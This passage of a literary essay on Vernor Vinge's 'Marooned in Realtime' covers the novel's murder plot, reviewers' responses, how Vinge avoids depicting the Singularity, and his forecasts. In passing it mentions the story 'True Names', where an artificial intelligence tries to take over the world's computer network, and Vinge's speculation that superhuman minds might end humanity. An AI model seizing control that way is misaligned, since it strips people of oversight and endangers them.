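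Lu's discovery does not establish which of those possibilities is correct. Three vanished civilizations make a purely local accident less likely, and they weaken any explanation based on events peculiar to Earth. But Raines could answer that intelligent species are all as bad as humans, and Chanson that the same exterminators visited all three. Chanson's theory arguably gains the most, because it has always required a killer at large in the galaxy, and Lu has found two more civilizations that such a killer may have destroyed.

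### Settling down or jumping onward

The theories matter because the settlers have to decide what to do next. Yelén and Marta want to found a civilization that can grow. Earlier groups tried and died out because they had too few people, so the Korolevs waited until megayear fifty solely to include the hundred people from the Peace Authority's bobble. The Korolevs have also stored zygotes, or fertilized eggs, to raise a larger population. Everyone except the Robinsons has put off having children until the colony is established.

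Tammy expects the low-techs to reach the high-techs' level within a few decades, and Wil tells her that the town will have several thousand people before she turns a hundred. The Korolevs ultimately want this new civilization to bring about its own Singularity. If Blumenthal and Lu are right, that would let the survivors follow everyone else by the same route, some fifty million years later. If Raines is right, the Korolevs are making it possible for humanity to destroy itself again. If Chanson is right, growth would mainly make the colony a bigger target.

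The Robinsons don't want to settle. They plan to keep jumping forward and watching the world change, and the Goodreads review describes their faction as tourists who hope to see the end of the universe. Tammy asks Wil to imagine spending his whole life in one house at the bottom of a deep valley, hearing stories about other places but never being able to visit them. She feels that way after six weeks in Korolev, as the town is officially called. Her family's party is also a recruiting event, and its main attraction is a film of their travels. Wil has already begun to wonder what they are trying to sell.

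The colony has nobody to spare, so every family that leaves makes the plan less likely to work for those who stay. Other settlers object to the Korolevs themselves. Steve Fraley, the New Mexicans' president, thinks that rescuing the Peace Authority's people puts the whole species at risk. Stoddard thinks Vinge treats the politics fairly, because the novel raises the worry that the Korolevs' near-monopoly on advanced technology could turn into authoritarian rule, even though the couple aren't a government. By the time of Marta's death, many people have some reason to want the plan stopped or run by someone else.

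### Who killed Marta Korolev

The killer is Chanson, who has spent centuries warning of extermination. He acts on his invasion theory, having convinced himself that the enemy is still at work among the survivors. Guided by Marta's diary, Wil makes Chanson believe that he is closing in on him. Chanson responds by taking over the automated weapons and machines of every high-tech except Lu and turning them on her and the settlement. Lu wins, but about half of the remaining human beings die.

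Wil also exposes another high-tech, who had sabotaged the Korolevs' medical equipment and zygote bank while keeping a hidden bank of his own and the machines to bring the embryos to term. If the plan had worked, only he could have repopulated the Earth, and he would presumably have ruled it. Wil tricks him into fleeing without his equipment, which gives the colony the means to recover from its losses.

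Some readers aren't sure that Marta's death counts as murder. Michael S. Schiffer, commenting on Walton's essay, compares it to kidnapping and observes that leaving someone on an island for forty years wouldn't normally be called murder. Most courts in Wil's own century are stricter and treat bobbling a person by force for more than a hundred years as manslaughter. A thief bobbled Wil for far longer than that, so under their rule Wil is himself a manslaughter victim while he investigates Marta's death. Marta's killer shut her out of a bobble instead of trapping her in one, but he took the same things from her that the thief took from Wil, and he also ensured that she would die.

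Reviewers disagreed about how well *Marooned in Realtime* works as a detective story. Kirkus Reviews (1986) enjoyed the "good old-fashioned murder-mystery," especially the discovery that there are two dangerous megalomaniacs in the settlement. Publishers Weekly was unimpressed by the mystery and preferred Marta's diary and the argument over what happened to humanity. BigEnk sides with Publishers Weekly about the ending, finding it rushed and noting that the detective suggests he more or less knew the answer all along. Another reader on Goodreads complains that Wil solves the case in the last chapter with almost no clues. The complaint about the ending seems justified, but the solution also shows what believing one of the theories can lead a person to do.

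Chanson's guilt as a murderer doesn't show that his theory is false, and his evidence from Norcross and Charon is no weaker or stronger than before. Ramshackle Vampire thinks Vinge favors the Singularity explanation but notes that he never says so outright. The novel doesn't establish whether the vanished people survived, left by choice, or went anywhere, who made the craters, or whether Lu's two alien civilizations met the same fate. Wil could frighten Chanson into revealing himself because he understood what a guilty man would fear, but if the Singularity theory is correct, nobody in the settlement could understand the people responsible for the disappearance that well.

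## How the novel presents the Singularity, and where critics object

Every character in *Marooned in Realtime* was in a bobble or far from Earth when humanity disappeared, so Vinge never has to describe the event. He can show what led up to it and what it left behind, while readers know no more than the characters do about the event itself.

In *Singularity: Vernor Vinge*, a survey of Vinge's career for the New England Science Fiction Association, Mark L. Olson suggests that Vinge set the novel so late because nobody can write about the Singularity, and "if they could, it wouldn't be a Singularity". This makes Campbell's old rejection part of the definition. It also helps explain why leaving the disappearance unexplained doesn't feel like a trick. Detective stories usually hide the solution by having a witness withhold something, but nobody in the settlement knows what happened.

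### Other ways to avoid showing it

Many writers who face this problem keep somebody of ordinary intelligence near the event, and the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Singularity* lists examples. In Greg Bear's *Blood Music*, a biological transformation spreads through the population, but a few immune people remain to watch it. In Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), superhuman minds remake the solar system while still recognizably human characters watch from outside. Other novels, among them David Marusek's *Counting Heads* (2005), build toward a Singularity and end before it arrives.

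A writer who includes a witness to the Singularity can show more of it, but has to invent what the witness sees. Vinge told Lightspeed that Stross's *Accelerando*, which runs from the 2010s to the 2070s, was probably the most courageous walk through the Singularity. He also recalled Stross saying that by the 2070s part of the book he was no longer seriously claiming to describe what such a world would be like. A story that ends before the Singularity avoids this difficulty but can't show the aftermath. *Marooned in Realtime* shows the approach through the survivors' memories and the aftermath through the empty Earth, without needing a witness to the event itself.

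Vinge found a different solution for *A Fire Upon the Deep*, where the laws of nature limit how intelligent anything can become in each part of the galaxy. Near the center, in the Unthinking Depths, even human-level intelligence is impossible. The Slow Zone, farther out, includes Earth and allows human minds but not superhuman ones. Beyond that, ships can travel faster than light, and the outermost region, the Transcend, has godlike beings. In Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens, it will be "very obvious"*, Vinge explained that the Zones make the Singularity a matter of space instead of time. Noah Smith draws the same contrast in Noahpinion's *Go read some Vernor Vinge* (2024), observing that the two bobble novels solve the problem by splitting up the world in time.

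The Zones in *A Fire Upon the Deep* allow superhuman beings to speak, which is risky. In a conversation Vinge paraphrased for Gizmodo, some humans ask a superhuman intelligence for help against the Blight, the book's villain. It replies that it is like a homeowner whose neighbor is poisoning the plants, and that it doesn't want a shooting match with him. The reply is funny, but a god whose motives resemble a homeowner's is not beyond human understanding. *Marooned in Realtime* avoids this risk because its superhuman people never speak.

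### Whether the novel came first

Stephens calls *Marooned in Realtime* "the first work of SF explicitly devoted to the technological Singularity", and Walton makes a similar claim. Whether they are right depends on whether they mean the word "Singularity", the event or the argument.

Vinge had already used the word "Singularity" in print in 1983, but *Marooned in Realtime* may well be the first story to contain it. The earliest fictional example in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction comes from Marc Stiegler's "The Gentle Seduction", which *Analog* printed in April 1989, nearly three years after it began serializing Vinge's novel. The dictionary depends on readers to send in quotations, and probably nobody has sent one from the novel.

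Science fiction depicted this kind of disappearance before it was called the Singularity. In Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* (1953), the last human children develop psychic powers, join a cosmic mind and leave the adults behind. Sullivan (2005), in *Which Singularity Don't You Want?*, a post to a science fiction newsgroup, treats this as an earlier image of the same disappearance but remarks that psychic powers and the Singularity don't mix well. Clarke anticipated the empty planet, but nobody in his book builds a mind greater than their own, which for Vinge is the essential step.

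*Blood Music* is a much stronger rival. Its researcher makes his own cells intelligent, and they transform him and then other people. The original story appeared in *Analog* in June 1983, five months after Vinge's column, and Bear expanded it into a novel in 1985. Vinge listed it among the sources for his 1993 essay on the Singularity. As a depiction of the Singularity, it has a better claim than *Marooned in Realtime*, because it shows technology rapidly changing human life into posthuman life, while Vinge's novel doesn't depict the event.

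Vinge had also come close to the Singularity in his earlier fiction. "Original Sin" (1972) features humans from after a Singularity, although he didn't yet have the term. Olson admires how little the story explains. One character asks in passing whether another remembers spaceships, and the humans' only visible gadget looks like a pile of cloth with a sparkly light in it. In "True Names" (1981), two hackers defeat an artificial intelligence that is about to take over the world's computer network. The fight leaves them with so much power that they have to work out how to give it up, so the story stops just short of a Singularity.

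The novel's best claim to originality is its argument for the Singularity, which one character makes step by step and by name. Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) already contained an argument about machines overtaking people, and Stephens notes that Butler's characters reject advanced technology because of it. But Butler's machines improve by a kind of natural selection, and his characters fear losing their place to them rather than facing a future they can't understand. *Marooned in Realtime* therefore seems to be the first novel that both names the Singularity and argues for it.

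Other writers soon took up the term. A character in Stiegler's story mistakenly credits the idea to two people, "Vernor and Vinge". By 1994, according to the Historical Dictionary, the magazine *Science Fiction Eye* was joking that enthusiasm for the Singularity was an illness whose sufferers considered microelectronics a doomed industry. In Ken MacLeod's *The Stone Canal* (1996), a speaker vows that people will control the Singularity as they learned to control fire. Vinge's essay was also in circulation by then, so it is hard to tell how much of this came from the novel. Most of the later writers in the SF Encyclopedia's entry kept the idea but had characters witness the Singularity, instead of leaving it as a gap in the story as Vinge did.

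### Vinge's own forecasts

Vinge gave his own view of the Singularity in an afterword to the 1986 book. According to Varga, he predicted a metamorphosis of the human animal that nobody could foresee but that his readers might live through. He also wondered whether it had already happened to extraterrestrial species, and whether that was why we haven't heard from them. Vinge expected the Singularity in the near future, though his characters can only guess that it happened in their distant past.

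Vinge kept returning to the link between the Singularity and Fermi's paradox. In 2003 he told Blaschke that the two were almost "the dual of each other", meaning that they are matching mysteries, one about the near future and the other about space. In his talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) ranked both among the most important practical mysteries humans face.

A weakness of the comparison is that a civilization can be incomprehensible without being invisible. Vinge told Richard Marshall of the magazine *3:AM* that he expected a Singularity on Earth to be "strikingly evident", probably with spectacular physical effects that no ordinary human understood. If the same is true of alien Singularities, they should make alien life easier to detect, unless the aliens all depart as humanity seems to in the novel.

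Vinge (1993) stated his view most fully in *Technological Singularity*, an essay he presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA. He predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The abstract of the original version, *The Singularity*, adds that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended".

This is more than two centuries earlier than in the novel, but Vinge had not necessarily changed his mind. In the novel's history, the plagues and the Peace Authority hold back progress, and Vinge had already written in the 1986 afterword that readers might see the Singularity themselves. The later date also helps the plot by leaving time for a stateless society to flourish and for travelers to set out with very different levels of technology.

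The essay lists four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- computers that become superhumanly intelligent on their own;
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users;
- links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

Vinge told Marshall that *Marooned in Realtime* and "Bookworm, Run!" were his stories about amplification. He liked this route because humans could remain active participants. In the essay he also thought it was probably much easier than building a mind from nothing, since the hardest problems of development are already solved in human beings. He had hoped to show that it was also safer, but couldn't. Amplifying individuals might create "a rather sinister elite", and humans have inherited a deadly attitude to competition that a newly built mind might lack.

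By 2026, machine intelligence had advanced much further than direct links between brains and computers. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the AI company Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI.

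The essay is also darker than the novel. Vinge considered the physical extinction of humanity a real possibility after the Singularity and suspected that it might not be the worst outcome, because superhuman minds could keep humanlike minds as specialized components. This complicates the settlers' quarrel over names, because Chanson's word and Blumenthal's would both be correct if superhuman minds had killed everyone else.

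### The objections

In the introduction to *Singularities*, the literary scholar Joshua Raulerson (2013) argues that the novel raises each rival theory only to dismiss it, leaving transcendence as the only answer. He parodies this attitude by calling ecological crisis "Tree-hugging nonsense!" and nuclear war "So twentieth century".

This overstates how much the novel settles. Nobody refutes Chanson's evidence or proves Raines wrong, and Olson praises Vinge for letting the characters give their own answers without supplying one himself. But Raulerson is right about which explanation the book favors. Chanson is a murderer, and Raines despises people. The supporters of the Singularity theory are Lu, who saves the settlement, and Blumenthal, who lived closest to the disappearance. Vinge makes their theory attractive partly by making them trustworthy, which isn't evidence of what happened in the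 23rd century. This has persuaded many readers. In *Murder in deep time*, Walton states as fact that everyone disappeared in a Singularity, and the SF Encyclopedia's entry on Vinge compares the Earth to an "abandoned playground" that an evolving humanity has left behind.

A reader who accepts the theory may still wonder why nobody stayed. Some people would surely have refused to change, and Sullivan doubts that any such process would be so fast or universal. Vinge also expected some people to refuse, since he wrote that the best outcome would include kind treatment for those who remained unaltered. The most likely answer is that some people did stay but died out before the Dasguptas arrived, which may have been about two centuries later. The people in bobbles were also left behind, although most hadn't chosen to be.

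The departing people's failure to leave a message is harder to explain. If they could achieve any goal they could state, they could have put a durable sign beside every bobble. Perhaps they no longer cared, or perhaps they left signs that the survivors can't recognize, but neither explanation can be tested. Vinge had an obvious reason to leave the message out, since a readable one would have ended the argument the book depends on.

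Sullivan's more basic complaint is that the disappearance was a "plot device" that readers shouldn't mistake for the concept of the Singularity. He calls the extreme version, in which everyone on Earth turns into software within hours and may then leave the physical universe, the "Technorapture". Vinge's original idea was more modest. It doesn't require anyone to vanish, and in *A Fire Upon the Deep* the superhuman Powers stay in the universe.

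The objection is correct, but Vinge had a practical reason for making humanity disappear. If superhuman people had still been living on Earth, Wil would have met them, and Vinge would have had to write their dialogue. Removing them is the simplest way to avoid this, though it also encourages readers to think that a Singularity means humanity's departure.

Sullivan also points out that failing to predict a world is different from being unable to understand it. Humans might be able to understand a posthuman society even if they couldn't create it or keep up with it. The novel can't test this, because nobody is left to explain anything. In Vinge's example, Mark Twain has someone to show him the 21st century. If Twain had arrived alone in the ruins of Los Angeles, he would have learned very little about the people who had lived there, however ordinary they were. The survivors lack information,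 so their bafflement doesn't show that they lack the intelligence to understand a posthuman society.

The best-known jibe at the Singularity comes from a character in MacLeod's *The Cassini Division* (1998), who calls it "the Rapture for nerds". *Marooned in Realtime* invites the comparison by including a man who believes in the actual Rapture. In both theories, humanity rises to a higher state and leaves an empty world to those who missed it. The believer expects another chance, and the Korolevs similarly want to rebuild civilization until it reaches a Singularity and, in Olson's words, "this time not miss it". Vinge reinforced the comparison with religion by ending the 1993 essay with the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes once it has outgrown human comprehension.

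Vinge nevertheless wanted to keep the Singularity and religion apart. He told Blaschke that bringing the Singularity into religion before it happened would only give religious claims "new clothing". Ramshackle Vampire defends the novel by arguing that life goes on for those left behind and remains interesting. Sullivan adds that in MacLeod's book the nerds turn out to be right.

A better reply is that the Singularity depends on ordinary steps that could fail. In his 2007 talk, Vinge described the signs of failure: large software projects would collapse in more and more spectacular ways, hardware manufacturers would slow down because nobody could make proper use of better hardware, and in 2040 elderly nerds in retirement homes would be asking where the Singularity was. The believer in the settlement has no comparable list of signs that would show he was wrong. Blumenthal and Lu don't have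 one either, because the event they are arguing about ended fifty million years ago and they can no longer watch for such signs.
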